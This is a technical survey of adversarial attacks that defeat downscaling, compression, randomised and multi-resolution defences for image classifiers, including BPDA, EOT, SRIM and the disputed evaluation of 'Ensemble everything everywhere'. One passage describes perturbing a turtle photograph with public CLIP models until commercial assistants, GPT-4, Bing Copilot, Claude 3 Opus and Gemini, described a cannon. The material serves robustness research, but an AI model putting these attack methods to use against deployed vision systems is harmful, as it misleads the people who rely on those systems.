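*Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) recommends antialiasing, which widens the window so that every source pixel contributes. This is a good defence against attacks that hide a second picture in the few pixels the resize uses, because the attacker would have to change the source image extensively. However, an adversarial perturbation can already change every pixel slightly, so antialiasing does not exclude it. Antialiasing does restrict the attacker slightly, because the widened windows overlap and the attacker can no longer set the change to each pixel in the downscaled image quite independently.

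Some resizes even enlarge the perturbation. Bicubic scaling uses negative weights at the edges of its window. With a common version of the cubic curve, sampled midway between two pixels, the weights along a row are −1/16, 9/16, 9/16 and −1/16. They add up to 1, but their absolute values add up to 1.25. If the attacker shifts the pixels with negative weights the opposite way from the others, the change grows by a factor of 1.25 both horizontally and vertically, so 8 levels become 12.5 on the small image. Fixed-width bicubic scaling at k = 4 samples at exactly this midpoint. The limit of ε that Guo and colleagues proved requires non-negative weights, so it does not apply here.

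### Computing the attack through a resize

An attacker does not have to design block-constant perturbations by hand. Downscaling is linear, so one can write the small image as y = Dx, where D is a table of weights. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss ℓ with respect to the full-size pixels is

∇ₓℓ = Dᵀ ∇ᵧℓ.

Each source pixel receives the gradient of the low-resolution pixel it contributes to, multiplied by its weight. With block averaging at k = 4, all 16 pixels in a block receive one sixteenth of the same gradient. The sign step keeps only the gradient's sign, so all 16 pixels move by the full step in the same direction. Projected gradient descent therefore arrives at a block-constant perturbation without an added constraint. If it starts from the unaltered image, each step matches the same attack run directly on the low-resolution classifier, except for clipping at black and white.

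Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, note that computing gradients through the whole system is often enough to defeat a smooth filter. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) compares this with a cruder approach, in which the attacker computes gradients as if the filter were absent. The tested model resamples each image in imitation of the retina. Gradients through the whole system always found adversarial examples more effectively, though the test covered only two images. One would expect this result, because the cruder gradient includes fine detail that the resampling discards, so part of every step has no effect.

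### Filters without a useful gradient

JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction are clear cases of gradient masking because they involve rounding. A rounding function has a slope of zero everywhere except at its jumps, where the slope is undefined. The chain rule multiplies by that slope, so the attacker gets a gradient of zero, which gives no direction to follow.

For such cases, Athalye and colleagues introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), the attack that Ho and Vasconcelos used against DISCO. The attacker first runs the image through the real filter and the classifier and computes the loss. In the backward pass, the attacker replaces the filter's slope with that of a smooth function that resembles the filter. The attacker then uses the resulting gradient to change the original image and repeats the procedure.

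Many filters return an image that looks much like the one they received, so the simplest smooth stand-in is a function that changes nothing, with a slope of 1. The gradient at the current image x̂ is then approximately

∇ₓ h(g(x)) at x = x̂ ≈ ∇ₓ h(x) at x = g(x̂).

The attacker computes the classifier's gradient at the filtered image and applies it to the unfiltered one, which treats the filter as having a slope of 1. This is a sensible approximation for rounding, because the rounded value rises in steps but on average as fast as the original. A slope of 1 is therefore right over several steps, but it is wrong at almost every point, so the attack often needs more iterations. Athalye and colleagues also found that the real filter has to stay in the forward calculation. When they used the approximation in both the forward and backward calculations, the attack became many times weaker against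 one defence and completely ineffective against another.

A slope of 1 is a poor guess for a filter that rebuilds the image, as the attacks on IRAD showed. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) gets a better estimate by training a neural network to imitate the filter, in this case an image compressor, and taking the gradient from that network.

The results of Räber and colleagues also show a limit of the argument that a filter and a classifier make another classifier. An attacker who knows the filter can optimise through it but is not guaranteed to succeed. They attacked ResNet-50 behind several compressors with a budget of 8/255. Behind JPEG, the classifier kept 0.24% accuracy. Behind MRIC, a learned compressor that can replace discarded detail with plausible invented texture, it kept 12.2% with little invented texture and 21.1% with more. They argue that gradient masking does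 not explain the difference. However, their standard attack took only ten steps, and they tried fewer kinds of attack on MRIC than on the other compressors, so better attacks may lower these figures. For plain downscaling, the budget calculation addresses the argument's limit by tying the system's robust accuracy to that of a specific low-resolution classifier. There is no such calculation for a compressor that invents texture.

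### Filters that change at random

A defender can also choose the resize at random for each image. A gradient computed through one random choice is correct for that choice and may be useless for the next. The remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), in which the attacker maximises the average success over all the choices the filter might make. If t is one such choice, drawn from a known distribution T, then

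∇ₓ E[h(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ h(t(x))].

The gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients, so at every step the attacker can draw some transformations at random, compute the gradient through each and average the results. Changes that help the attack at most scales add up, while those that help at only one tend to cancel. If the random filter also involves rounding, the attacker uses BPDA for each draw before averaging.

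Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, developed EOT for another purpose. They wanted perturbations that kept working when a camera viewed the object from a new angle, because ordinary ones failed. For each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they picked a random wrong class and optimised the perturbation over random rescaling, rotation, shifts, brightness changes and noise. When they applied 1,000 new random transformations to each result, the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label 96.4% of the time on average. It gave a correct label 0.9% of the time, compared with 70.0% for the unaltered photographs. A 3D-printed turtle made with the same method was classified as "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs.

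The attacker needs a larger perturbation to do this, and generally the wider the range of transformations, the larger it has to be. Randomness therefore gives the defender some protection, though apparently not much. *DRIFT* (2025) reports that JPEG compression and a defence that applies several random transformations both fall to near-zero accuracy against adaptive attacks of this kind.

Guo and colleagues (2026) studied a related case, in which the AI editor shrinks the photograph by a fixed factor that the person perturbing it does not know. A perturbation computed for one size works only near that size. One published method, applied at about one megapixel, changed the edited picture by 0.189 on the scale of perceptual difference at k = 2, but by only 0.077 at k = 8.

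Averaging over factors with EOT works better at some factors than others. With the researchers' own objective, EOT changed the edited picture by 0.473 at k = 2 and 0.518 at k = 4, but by only 0.382 at k = 8, because the average favours the middle of the range. Their method, SRIM, tracks the effect at a handful of factors and spends most steps on the one where the perturbation is currently weakest. Its effect was between 0.463 and 0.515 at every factor from 2 to 8. They also prove, in a simplified model, that the best achievable effect at the weakest factor declines only with the logarithm of the range's width. Keeping the factor secret would therefore hinder an attacker only modestly.

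### Attacks on full-size photographs

Most classifiers already apply a known filter, because they shrink large photographs to their own input size. In *A strategy creating high-resolution adversarial images against convolutional neural networks*, Leprevost, Topal and colleagues (2022) exploited this by taking the noise from attacks that work at the classifier's input size and transferring it to photographs at their original resolution. In tests on ten networks trained on ImageNet, 900 of 1,000 attempts succeeded, meaning that the network gave the wrong class a probability of at least 0.55. The underlying attack was an evolutionary algorithm, which improves random changes by trial and error and needs no gradient.

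A later version, the "noise blowing-up" method, is close to a practical form of the block-constant construction. The attacker shrinks the photograph, finds a perturbation for the small picture, enlarges that perturbation and adds it to the original. When the classifier shrinks the photograph again, something close to the small perturbation reappears. Topal, Mancellari and colleagues (2024) tested the method with seven attacks, ten networks and 100 photographs. The attack succeeded in 75% of cases when the attacker wanted a particular label and in 64% when any wrong label would do. A slight change to the method raised success to over 98.9%. The initial failures may have occurred because smoother methods of enlarging and shrinking do not cancel exactly, as copying pixels and then averaging them would.

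### Jetley, Lord and Torr's experiment with AlexNet

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, go further and argue that no filter can remove a network's weak points without also removing what it uses to recognise objects. They tested downscaling on AlexNet, which takes images 227 pixels a side, using 2,000 randomly selected ImageNet images. Before passing each image to the network, they shrank it to between 200 and 100 pixels a side with bicubic interpolation and enlarged it to 227 again.

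Jetley and colleagues computed the perturbations with DeepFool on AlexNet without the resizing step. They then multiplied the perturbations by factors from 1 to 10 and measured the fooling rate, the percentage of images whose predicted label changed.

| Smallest side (pixels) | Clean accuracy (%) | Mean length of perturbation after resizing | Fooling rate, original perturbation (%) | Doubled (%) | × 5 (%) | × 10 (%) |
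|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 227 (no resizing) | 57.75 | 63.96 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 55.80 | 53.19 | 32.75 | 77.25 | 94.35 | 97.65 |
| 150 | 53.50 | 46.86 | 35.55 | 58.35 | 89.25 | 95.65 |
| 120 | 51.75 | 41.92 | 36.15 | 49.80 | 82.95 | 92.90 |
| 100 | 48.10 | 37.98 | 41.65 | 49.25 | 74.80 | 88.30 |

Shrinking images to 200 pixels cut DeepFool's fooling rate from 100% to 32.75% and lowered clean accuracy by under 2 points, but doubling the perturbation brought the fooling rate at that size back up to 77.25%. DeepFool stops almost as soon as it has crossed a boundary, so a slight weakening of the original perturbation is enough to return the image to its old class.

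Shrinking images to 100 pixels instead of 200 raised the fooling rate for the original perturbations from 32.75% to 41.65%, although less of the perturbation remained. This is probably because stronger shrinking damages the picture itself, so labels change more easily. When Jetley and colleagues doubled the perturbations, the smaller size protected better, with a fooling rate of 49.25% at 100 pixels and 77.25% at 200. At 100 pixels, the perturbations had to be ten times their original size to reach 88.30%.

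The resizing step made an unaware attacker use a perturbation several times as long, but even a tenfold increase left it tiny beside the image. The average image had a length of about 26,800, compared with 64 for the average original perturbation. Assuming pixel values from 0 to 255, which fits the length of the images, the original perturbation changed a typical value by a sixth of a level. Ten times that is 1.6 levels, far below the 8 that the standard ℓ∞ budget allows.

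#### Why the vulnerable directions might be the useful ones

The broader thesis of Jetley and colleagues concerns directions in image space, which are patterns that can be added to an image in varying strength. They measured how sharply the boundary of each class curves to find patterns to which a network's decisions are especially sensitive. Adding a faint pattern of diamond-shaped stripes made one network classify almost any picture as a frog. The response hardly depended on the rest of the picture.

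Jetley and colleagues then kept only the components of each image along a limited number of such directions. In many cases this preserved much of the network's accuracy, while the components along the least curved directions contributed little. Adversarial perturbations from several attacks also lay largely along the directions the network was sensitive to. When the researchers confined DeepFool to a chosen set of directions, it found small perturbations only if the set included those the network used for classification. They conclude that the network recognises a frog partly by these patterns, and that an attacker adds the same patterns to an image.

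If this is right, removing a sensitive direction with a filter lowers clean accuracy, while the network stays open to attack along any sensitive direction the filter keeps. The table supports the first claim, since clean accuracy fell at every step, by almost 10 points in total. It supports the second less directly because, as Jetley and colleagues acknowledge, they were transferring perturbations from one network to a modified one. Enlarging an old perturbation is not the same as computing a new one through the resize.

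They did take a step towards an adaptive attack by confining DeepFool to the patterns that survive shrinking to 100 and 120 pixels, and found it as effective as before. They compare this to attacking the resized network with full knowledge of it. Carlini and Wagner's blur experiment is a cleaner test because they optimised through the filter itself. They found that the attacker needed no larger perturbation, but their filter was much milder than a reduction from 227 to 100 pixels.

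AlexNet is also an old and rather inaccurate network, and later ones may rely on coarse and fine patterns in different proportions. Networks trained on attacked images keep a good part of their accuracy under attack, so a network can evidently use a pattern without being as easily fooled by changes to it. A filter could in principle remove patterns that matter greatly to attackers but only slightly to recognition. Jetley and colleagues show that some loss of accuracy is likely, but how much is lost for a given gain in robustness has to be measured.

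### Coarse perturbations may be visible or costly

Supporters of filtering can accept the budget calculation and still argue that a filter helps. A change of 8 levels has the same ℓ∞ size whether neighbouring pixels change independently or in blocks, but people find fine grain harder to notice than patches of the same contrast. If a filter forces the attacker to work in patches, the attacker may have to make a smaller change to stay unnoticed, which is a benefit to the defender that ε does not measure.

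The 2026 study of image editors gives this reply some support. With a budget of 4/255, perturbations optimised for a single image size of about one megapixel changed the photograph by 0.111 on the perceptual scale. Optimising the same objective over a range of scaling factors raised the change to 0.202 with EOT and 0.207 with SRIM. The usual pixel-by-pixel measures of image quality barely changed, so the extra visibility came from the perturbation's shape, not its size. Making other people's methods robust to scale did not always increase visibility, and for one of them it fell from 0.087 to 0.067.

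The attacker can also use a smaller budget. At 2/255, SRIM changed the edited picture by at least 0.336 at the three factors tested, while the best competing method reached only 0.246 with four times the budget. When Guo and colleagues compared methods at equal visibility, SRIM's effect at its weakest factor was 0.341, compared with 0.159 for the best published alternative. At least for these editors, a good method can get past the downscaling with a fairly inconspicuous perturbation.

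Researchers who attack full-size photographs do treat the visibility of their perturbations as a difficulty. *PoI+NBU* (Mancellari, Osman Topal and Leprévost, 2025) combines noise blowing-up with a method called "Pixels of Interest" to improve how the attacked photographs look.

Computing time is a weaker obstacle. SRIM took 176 seconds per photograph on one graphics processor, compared with 59 seconds for perturbations made for a single size. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. That seems right for an attacker who can prepare an image in advance, though a delay of minutes would matter to someone altering live video.

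The argument about visibility is harder to dismiss, but the evidence for it comes from a computed measure of perceptual difference, not from human viewers. Showing that the filter protects images in this way would require replacing ε with a limit that counts coarse changes more heavily than fine ones, then testing the filter against an adaptive attacker who must stay within that limit.

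## The case for classifying at several resolutions at once

An attacker who knows that a classifier shrinks images to 56 pixels a side can restrict the perturbation to changes that survive the shrinking. Supporters of the third position conclude from this that no single filter is enough. They want the classifier to decide from sharp and blurred copies of the image together. A perturbation would then have to work at every resolution, and they expect that an attacker can manage this only by changing what the picture shows.

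Fort and Lakshminarayanan take the idea from human vision. People recognise a cat at many distances and degrees of blur, and their eyes make constant small movements, so they judge from a stream of slightly different images. An ordinary classifier learns from single sharp frames. Fort and Lakshminarayanan suspect this difference is a main reason tiny perturbations mislead classifiers but not people. They also propose an "Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis", which holds that a model will be hard to fool if the perturbations that do fool it usually look meaningful to people.

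### How the copies share one budget

Suppose a classifier receives a 32 × 32 image together with copies averaged down to 16, 8 and 4 pixels a side. Each value in the smallest copy is the mean of 64 pixel values. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can move that mean by 8 levels only by moving all 64 values by 8 in the same direction. The attacker then cannot choose a different pattern for the same part of the image at the other resolutions.

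An attacker who settles for a change of 4 levels in the smallest copy has much more freedom, because 48 of the 64 values can go up by 8 while the other 16 go down by 8, in any arrangement. The shared budget therefore makes the attack harder but does not require the perturbation to look like anything. Whether a successful perturbation resembles the new class depends on which patterns the classifier has learned to use.

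All 3,072 values of the image still reach the classifier, because the stack includes a full-size copy. The stack therefore doesn't literally reduce the dimensions available to the attacker, although Fort and Lakshminarayanan describe it as an effective reduction.

### How "Ensemble everything everywhere" works

Fort and Lakshminarayanan built their defence for CIFAR-10 and for CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. It processes an image as follows:

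1. It makes four copies, at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels a side.
2. It adds random noise to each copy, enlarges the copy to 32 × 32 and adds noise again. It also shifts each copy by up to 3 pixels and slightly changes its contrast and colour.
3. It stacks the copies. Each has three colour channels, so the classifier receives 12 channels where it would normally receive 3.
4. It reads a prediction from many layers of the network as well as from the last one.
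5. It combines these predictions with a voting rule called CrossMax.

The network is usually ResNet-152, pretrained on ImageNet, with a new first layer that accepts 12 channels. Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained it for a few epochs on unattacked CIFAR images. The learning rate had to be small, because larger rates could give equally good clean accuracy but did not produce the robustness. Robust accuracy also peaked early in training and then declined.

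The noise is strong. In the description of the training, its standard deviation is 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 51 levels out of 255, though another passage gives 0.1. A change of 8 levels to a single value would disappear in such noise, but an attacker changes many values at once. Suppose part of the network adds up n values with weights of equal size. By matching the signs of the weights, the attacker can shift the sum by 8n, while independent noise with a standard deviation of 51 shifts it by about 51√n. The ratio is

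8n / 51√n = 8√n / 51,

which is 8.7 for the 3,072 values of the full-size copy and 1.1 for the 48 values of the smallest. On this simplified account the noise can hide a perturbation in the coarsest copy but not in the sharpest one. At 4 × 4 pixels it must also hide a good deal of the picture.

#### Predictions from several layers

Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained linear classifiers on the outputs of intermediate layers to read a prediction from each. When they attacked the final prediction of a ResNet-152, the intermediate predictions mostly kept the original class, and the probability of the attacker's class rose only in the very last layers. Attacks on early or middle layers likewise left the rest of the network mostly unaffected.

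This separation suggests that the layers could correct one another. But each of these attacks targeted one layer, so the other layers were like a filter the attacker did not know about. An adaptive attacker would optimise against all of them together.

#### The CrossMax rule

An attacker can defeat a system that averages its predictors' scores by fooling one predictor very strongly. CrossMax addresses this with an idea from the Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so one inflated bid does not set the price. CrossMax first subtracts each predictor's highest score from all of that predictor's scores. It then subtracts each class's highest resulting score from all of that class's scores, and takes the median for each class.

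In the following invented example, the image shows a dog, and an attacker has caused the third of three layers to give "cat" a high score.

| Class | Scores from layers 1, 2 and 3 | After the first subtraction | After the second subtraction | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 12, 6, 2 | 0, 0, −10 | 0, 0, −10 | 0 |
| Cat | 10, 5, 12 | −2, −1, 0 | −2, −1, 0 | −1 |
| Truck | 8, 0, 1 | −4, −6, −11 | 0, −2, −7 | −2 |

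The average of the original scores is 6.7 for "dog" and 9 for "cat", so averaging gives the wrong answer. The plain median is also wrong, at 6 for "dog" and 10 for "cat", because the first layer gives high scores to everything. CrossMax gives "dog", and the attacker has to fool a second layer to change that. For predictions from the layers of one network, Fort and Lakshminarayanan take the third-highest score for each class instead of the median, because early layers are less accurate than late ones.

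The order of the two subtractions strongly affected robust accuracy. With the same underlying predictors and a budget of 4/255, robust accuracy was 4% without either subtraction, 22% with both in the order given, and 0% with both in reverse order. The experiment cannot show whether CrossMax reached 22% by being a better voting method or by making the gradient harder for the attack to follow.

### The accuracy that Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported

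They tested the defence with the version of AutoAttack meant for models that use randomness, with perturbations of up to 8/255. The figures are percentages of images classified correctly.

| System | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several resolutions only | 89.2 | 41.4 | 65.7 | 25.0 |
| With predictions from several layers | 87.1 | 53.1 | 65.7 | 46.3 |
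| Three such networks combined | 90.2 | 71.9 | 67.7 | 48.2 |
| The same, trained briefly on attacked images | 87.0 | 78.1 | 61.2 | 51.3 |
| Best earlier network, trained on attacked images | – | 73.7 | – | 42.7 |

If these figures were right, a network never trained on attacked images would match the best specialised networks on CIFAR-10 and beat them on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 results come from only 128 images, so the 71.9% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

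Fort and Lakshminarayanan also list lower figures for the same systems. With the multi-resolution input alone, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 32.8% after the first attack in the suite and 21.9% after the second, well below the 41.4% in the table. This is likely because a randomized classifier gives different answers on different runs. An attack can count an image as lost after a single wrong answer, while the 41.4% probably comes from classifying the attacked images again with fresh noise. By the stricter count, the multi-resolution input protected about one image in five on CIFAR-10 and 13.3% of images on CIFAR-100, even against attacks that weren't designed for it.

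### Perturbations that people can read

Fort and Lakshminarayanan also offer visual evidence. They attacked their multi-resolution network with a perturbation budget of 128/255, sixteen times the usual one, and the changes made sense to a person. A pear gained an edge that divided it into two apples, the white of a cloud became snow on a mountain, and an elephant became green and spiky as the attack turned it into a dinosaur. When they started from a plain grey image, the attack produced recognisable pictures of the chosen class. An ordinary network and one trained on attacked images also classified an apple made this way as an apple. When they attacked either of those networks instead, only the attacked network classified the resulting image as an apple.

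Earlier research gives some reason to take such pictures seriously. Changing an image to raise an ordinary classifier's score for a class usually yields a grainy version of the starting image, but doing the same with a network trained on attacked images yields something that resembles the class. *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2019) found the same resemblance with randomised smoothing, which instead uses random noise to make classifiers robust. *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* (Ganz, Kawar and Elad, 2022) tested the converse by training classifiers to have gradients that make sense to people, and found that they became significantly more robust.

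So readable gradients and robustness tend to occur together, at least under these kinds of training, but the relation may not be simple. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) distinguishes weak, "Bayes-aligned" and excessive robustness, and links them to different degrees of readability and accuracy. And even if classifiers trained in one way tend to have both properties, another classifier with readable gradients may not be robust.

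#### Readable pictures from ordinary classifiers

Fort and Lakshminarayanan's own later experiments weaken the inference. They got readable pictures from ordinary, fragile classifiers by writing the perturbation as a sum of components instead of changing pixels directly. They used components of every size from 1 × 1 to 224 × 224, enlarged each to full size, and optimised them all together.

Much of the effect follows from the chain rule. In a component of 56 × 56 pixels, each pixel fills a block of 4 × 4 pixels in the full image, so its gradient is the sum of the gradients of those 16 pixels. If those gradients average m, the sum is 16m, and a gradient step of size α moves the whole block by 16αm. A step on the individual pixels would have moved the block's average by αm. The optimisation therefore changes patterns of this size 16 times as fast as before, and patterns the size of a pixel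 in a 7 × 7 component 1,024 times as fast. The attacker could still use fine noise alone, but gradient steps now reach a coarse solution first.

*Direct Ascent Synthesis* (Fort and Whitaker, 2025) developed this into an image generator. It used CLIP models, which score how well an image matches a text, without further training. Optimising the pixels directly gave noise-like patterns. Random shifts, added noise and the use of several CLIP models brought out some structure, and the sum over resolutions made the pictures coherent, even though CLIP models are easy to fool with small perturbations. The pictures' power spectrum fell roughly as 1/f², as it does in photographs.

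Fort and Whitaker explain that the images a model matches to a given description include both readable pictures and meaningless noise, and that which kind a search finds depends on the search method. A model is robust only if no misleading pattern exists within the perturbation budget, and finding a readable image is little evidence of that.

The multi-resolution classifier has a similar built-in bias. The three shrunken copies contribute only coarse changes to the gradient, and averaging over noise and random shifts removes more of the fine detail, so perturbations computed this way would look smoother than usual even if the classifier were easy to fool.

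Attackers can use the same construction. Fort and Lakshminarayanan used public CLIP models to optimise a photograph of a sea turtle towards the text "a cannon", then showed the result to commercial systems from 2024. With a perturbation budget of 30/255, GPT-4, Bing Copilot and Claude 3 Opus all described a cannon. Gemini Advanced did so only at 70/255, describing a cannon fired by a turtle in a red jacket.

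### The first attack and its error

Fort and Lakshminarayanan presented the defence at a NeurIPS workshop in December 2024. In November, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) had already reported in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* that they could reduce the defence's accuracy to nearly zero with an attack designed for it.

Their attack ran up to 20 rounds of projected gradient descent, each starting from the image the previous round had produced. In their code, the projection limited each value's distance from the image at the start of the round, not from the original image, so each round could add another 8 levels. Fort discovered the mistake when he tried to reproduce the result with code that tracked the size of the perturbation. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) gives the largest change as about 15.8 levels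 after two rounds, 23.6 after three and 30.5 after four. After 20 rounds it could reach 160 levels, or 63% of the full range, which is enough noise to obscure the picture.

Zhang confirmed the mistake to Fort on 10 December 2024, and Tramèr, the senior author, acknowledged it publicly two days later. The near-zero figure is therefore not evidence about robustness at 8/255.

### The corrected evaluation

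A corrected version followed in February 2025. Schlarmann, Croce and Hein had joined the team, and the last two are the creators of AutoAttack. On 100 test images, with the perturbation held to 8/255, Zhang and colleagues obtained these accuracies:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| Attack adapted to the defence | 10.9 | 13.6 |

With 100 images, the standard error of the lower figures is about 3 points, so the difference between the two datasets could easily be chance. The drop from AutoAttack to the adapted attack is far too large to be chance. Some robustness may remain, since an undefended network has practically none at the same budget, but it is a small fraction of what AutoAttack indicated.

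#### Why AutoAttack overestimated the defence

Zhang and colleagues attribute AutoAttack's failure to CrossMax and to the noise and shifts, which change randomly with every run. AutoAttack's version for random models averages gradients over several runs, as in EOT, but averaging over m runs reduces the random part of the gradient only by a factor of √m. Twenty runs reduce it by a factor of about 4.5, which may not be enough when the noise is several times as large as the perturbation.

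In the dog and cat example, CrossMax's final score for "cat" is the median, −1, which comes from layer 2. The final score for "dog" is fixed at 0 because "dog" is already the top class in the first two layers. A small change to the image can therefore affect the difference between the two scores only through layer 2, so the gradient gives the attacker no information from layers 1 and 3. With new noise, a different layer may supply the median. In a network with dozens of layers, successive attack steps follow different layers, and progress on one can undo progress on another.

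An attacker can avoid this by computing gradients through a smoother rule, such as the average over all layers, and using CrossMax only to check whether the attack has worked. This is similar to BPDA.

#### How the gradient masking came to light

Zhang and colleagues used two tests that do not depend on finding a better attack. In one, they plotted the loss over a small region around an image. An attacker can follow the local slope on a smooth surface, but on a jagged one the slope can be misleading at almost every point. The defence's surface was jagged, which is a sign of gradient masking.

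The other test was a unit test, which modifies the classification task so that a successful perturbation is certain to exist within the budget. A sound attack should find one nearly every time, but the pass rate was only 60%. The attack's failure to find perturbations on the real task is therefore poor evidence that none exist.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan had looked for gradient masking themselves. They replaced the ranking step of CrossMax with an ordinary average in a CIFAR-100 model also trained on attacked images. With the average and neither subtraction, the model kept 40.6% accuracy, compared with 57.8% for full CrossMax, and they concluded that accidental masking was unlikely. Their test could have revealed masking by the ranking step but not by the noise, which was present in every variant. The training on attacked images would also have provided some real robustness in any case.

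### Fort's reply

Fort accepts that adaptive attacks hurt the defence but argues that a good deal of robustness remains. He points out that Zhang and colleagues attacked a small demonstration version from a public notebook. He tested a version that used predictions from all 54 ResNet-152 layers used in the original design. With attacks correctly limited to 8/255, it kept more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100.

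Fort's figure is higher than the 13.6% in the corrected evaluation, and a larger set of layers may well be harder to attack. But Fort calls the figure preliminary, and a better attack could lower it. Even if it holds, it is less than half of the 46 to 48% originally reported for CIFAR-100 without training on attacked images.

Fort also questions what should count as a successful attack, arguing that the benchmark sometimes penalises a classifier for agreeing with people. At a lecture at the Swiss university EPFL in November 2024, he showed two images that his adaptive attack had altered within the 8/255 limit. The changes switched the classifier's answer from "house" to "road" on one and from "sea" to "mountain" on the other. Given a short list of classes, most of the audience gave the same wrong answers.

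The objection is reasonable in principle, because CIFAR photographs are tiny and often hard to make out, so a change of 8 levels could sometimes alter a person's judgement too. If that happens often, no classifier that agrees with people could reach 100% robust accuracy. But two chosen pictures cannot show how often this happens, and the short list of answers made agreement easier. A better test would draw successful attacks at random, mix them with unaltered photographs, and let viewers choose among all 100 classes.

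Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported a clean accuracy of about 66% on CIFAR-100. If the attacked version matched that, the adaptive attack overturned the correct answer on about 52% of all images. For the effect to raise accuracy from 13.6% to 47.9%, people would have to agree with the classifier's new answer on about two thirds of those images. Fort says only that perturbations affected people in similar ways "not infrequently".

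### Related work in 2026

Some later classifiers imitate another feature of the eye, which sees sharply only at the centre of its gaze. *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (2026) describes one such classifier, FDT. It did better than the standard model DeiT against all 12 adversarial attacks in the comparison, by 27% on average. The perturbations also seemed more concentrated on the meaningful parts of the image. "Ensemble everything everywhere" had been supported by both kinds of evidence too, so FDT's advantage would be more convincing if it survived an attack designed around how the model selects parts of the image.

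Fort has meanwhile helped to develop a more direct way of measuring how far a classifier's idea of a class differs from a person's. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, start from random noise and change it until a network assigns it to a class with over 90% confidence. They repeat this many times and ask in how many independent directions the resulting images vary. One of their measures is

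d = (Σλ)² / Σλ²,

where each λ is the variance of the images in one direction. If the variance is spread equally over m directions, d equals m.

For real CIFAR-10 photographs of one class, such as cats, the dimension d is about 10. For all the images that an ordinary network accepts as that class, it is about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. The accepted set fills nearly the whole space, so almost any picture is close to an image the network would confidently classify as a cat. In a simplified geometric model, the average squared distance from a random image to the accepted set falls from about 500 to about 50 as the set grows from a few dimensions to all 3,072.

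Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 networks and found that those with smaller accepted sets, in this sense, had higher robust accuracy. This fits the hope behind multi-resolution classification that a robust classifier would accept little besides pictures people recognise. But even in the most robust networks they examined, accepted images began to resemble the class only for the few classes whose sets had the fewest dimensions.

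## Where adversarial perturbations lie in the frequency spectrum

A low-pass filter can defend against a perturbation and also help show which frequencies the perturbation depends on. If removing the high frequencies from an attacked image restores the correct label, the perturbation evidently depended on them. But a different perturbation made only of low frequencies might also have worked. Much of the disagreement about where perturbations lie comes from assuming that attacks need the frequencies they use.

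Researchers use three experiments:

- In a filtering test, they compute a perturbation without restrictions, remove a band of frequencies from the attacked image and check whether the attack still works.
- In a band-limited attack, they allow only one band while computing the perturbation, so the attack makes the best of that band.
- For a sensitivity map, they compute no attack. They add a fixed wave of one frequency to many images, record the classifier's error rate and repeat this for each frequency.

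### Why the experiments can disagree

A simplified calculation shows how far the results can differ on the same model. For a small perturbation δ, the loss rises by about g · δ, where g is the gradient with respect to the pixels. One can rewrite both g and δ as sums of waves without changing their lengths or this product. Let p be the low-frequency share of the gradient's energy,

p = |g_low|² / |g|².

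Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and let p be the fraction of its squared ℓ2 norm in the low frequencies. With an ℓ2 budget of ε, the best unrestricted perturbation points along g and raises the loss by ε|g|, to first order. Filtering out that perturbation's high frequencies reduces the increase to p · ε|g|. The best perturbation made only of low frequencies raises the loss by √p · ε|g|.

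If p is 0.1, an attacker unaware of the filter keeps 10% of the perturbation's effect and would need ten times the budget to restore the full effect. An attacker who plans for the filter keeps 32% and would need about 3.2 times the budget.

A single wave has far less effect than the best combination of waves. One colour channel of a 224 × 224 image has 50,176 independent waves. If the gradient has the same energy in each, any one of them has 1/224 of that combination's effect. Measuring a sensitivity map therefore requires much larger perturbations than an attack does, and the map cannot show what an attacker could achieve by combining many waves.

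These ratios are only rough because real networks are not linear. Success rates can also hide a difference between bands, because they measure only whether a perturbation was strong enough. With a large perturbation budget, attacks in both bands may succeed almost every time, even if one band is several times as effective as the other.

The word "high" can also mislead because an image has many more fine waves than coarse ones. In a 224 × 224 image, only about 10% of the waves have fewer than 40 cycles across the image. White noise spreads its energy evenly over all the waves, so about 90% of that energy is above 40 cycles. For white noise, a graph of the total energy at each frequency rises, while a graph of the average energy per wave stays flat. Both kinds of graph appear in the literature.

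### Sensitivity maps and the trade between bands

In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) drew sensitivity maps for three versions of a CIFAR-10 network. One was trained normally, one on images with random noise added, and one on attacked images (adversarial training). They added each wave to every colour channel of 1,000 test images, with a Euclidean length of 4 for pixel values between 0 and 1. Over 32 × 32 pixels, this typically changes a pixel value by 32 levels out of 255, four times the standard limit for adversarial perturbations.

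The ordinary network made many errors when images were perturbed at any but the lowest frequencies. Noise training and adversarial training made the network much more robust at high frequencies but slightly less robust at the lowest ones. In another test, which used random noise restricted to the very lowest frequencies, the ordinary network's error rate was less than half that of the noise-trained and adversarially trained networks, though those two did far better than it on high-frequency noise.

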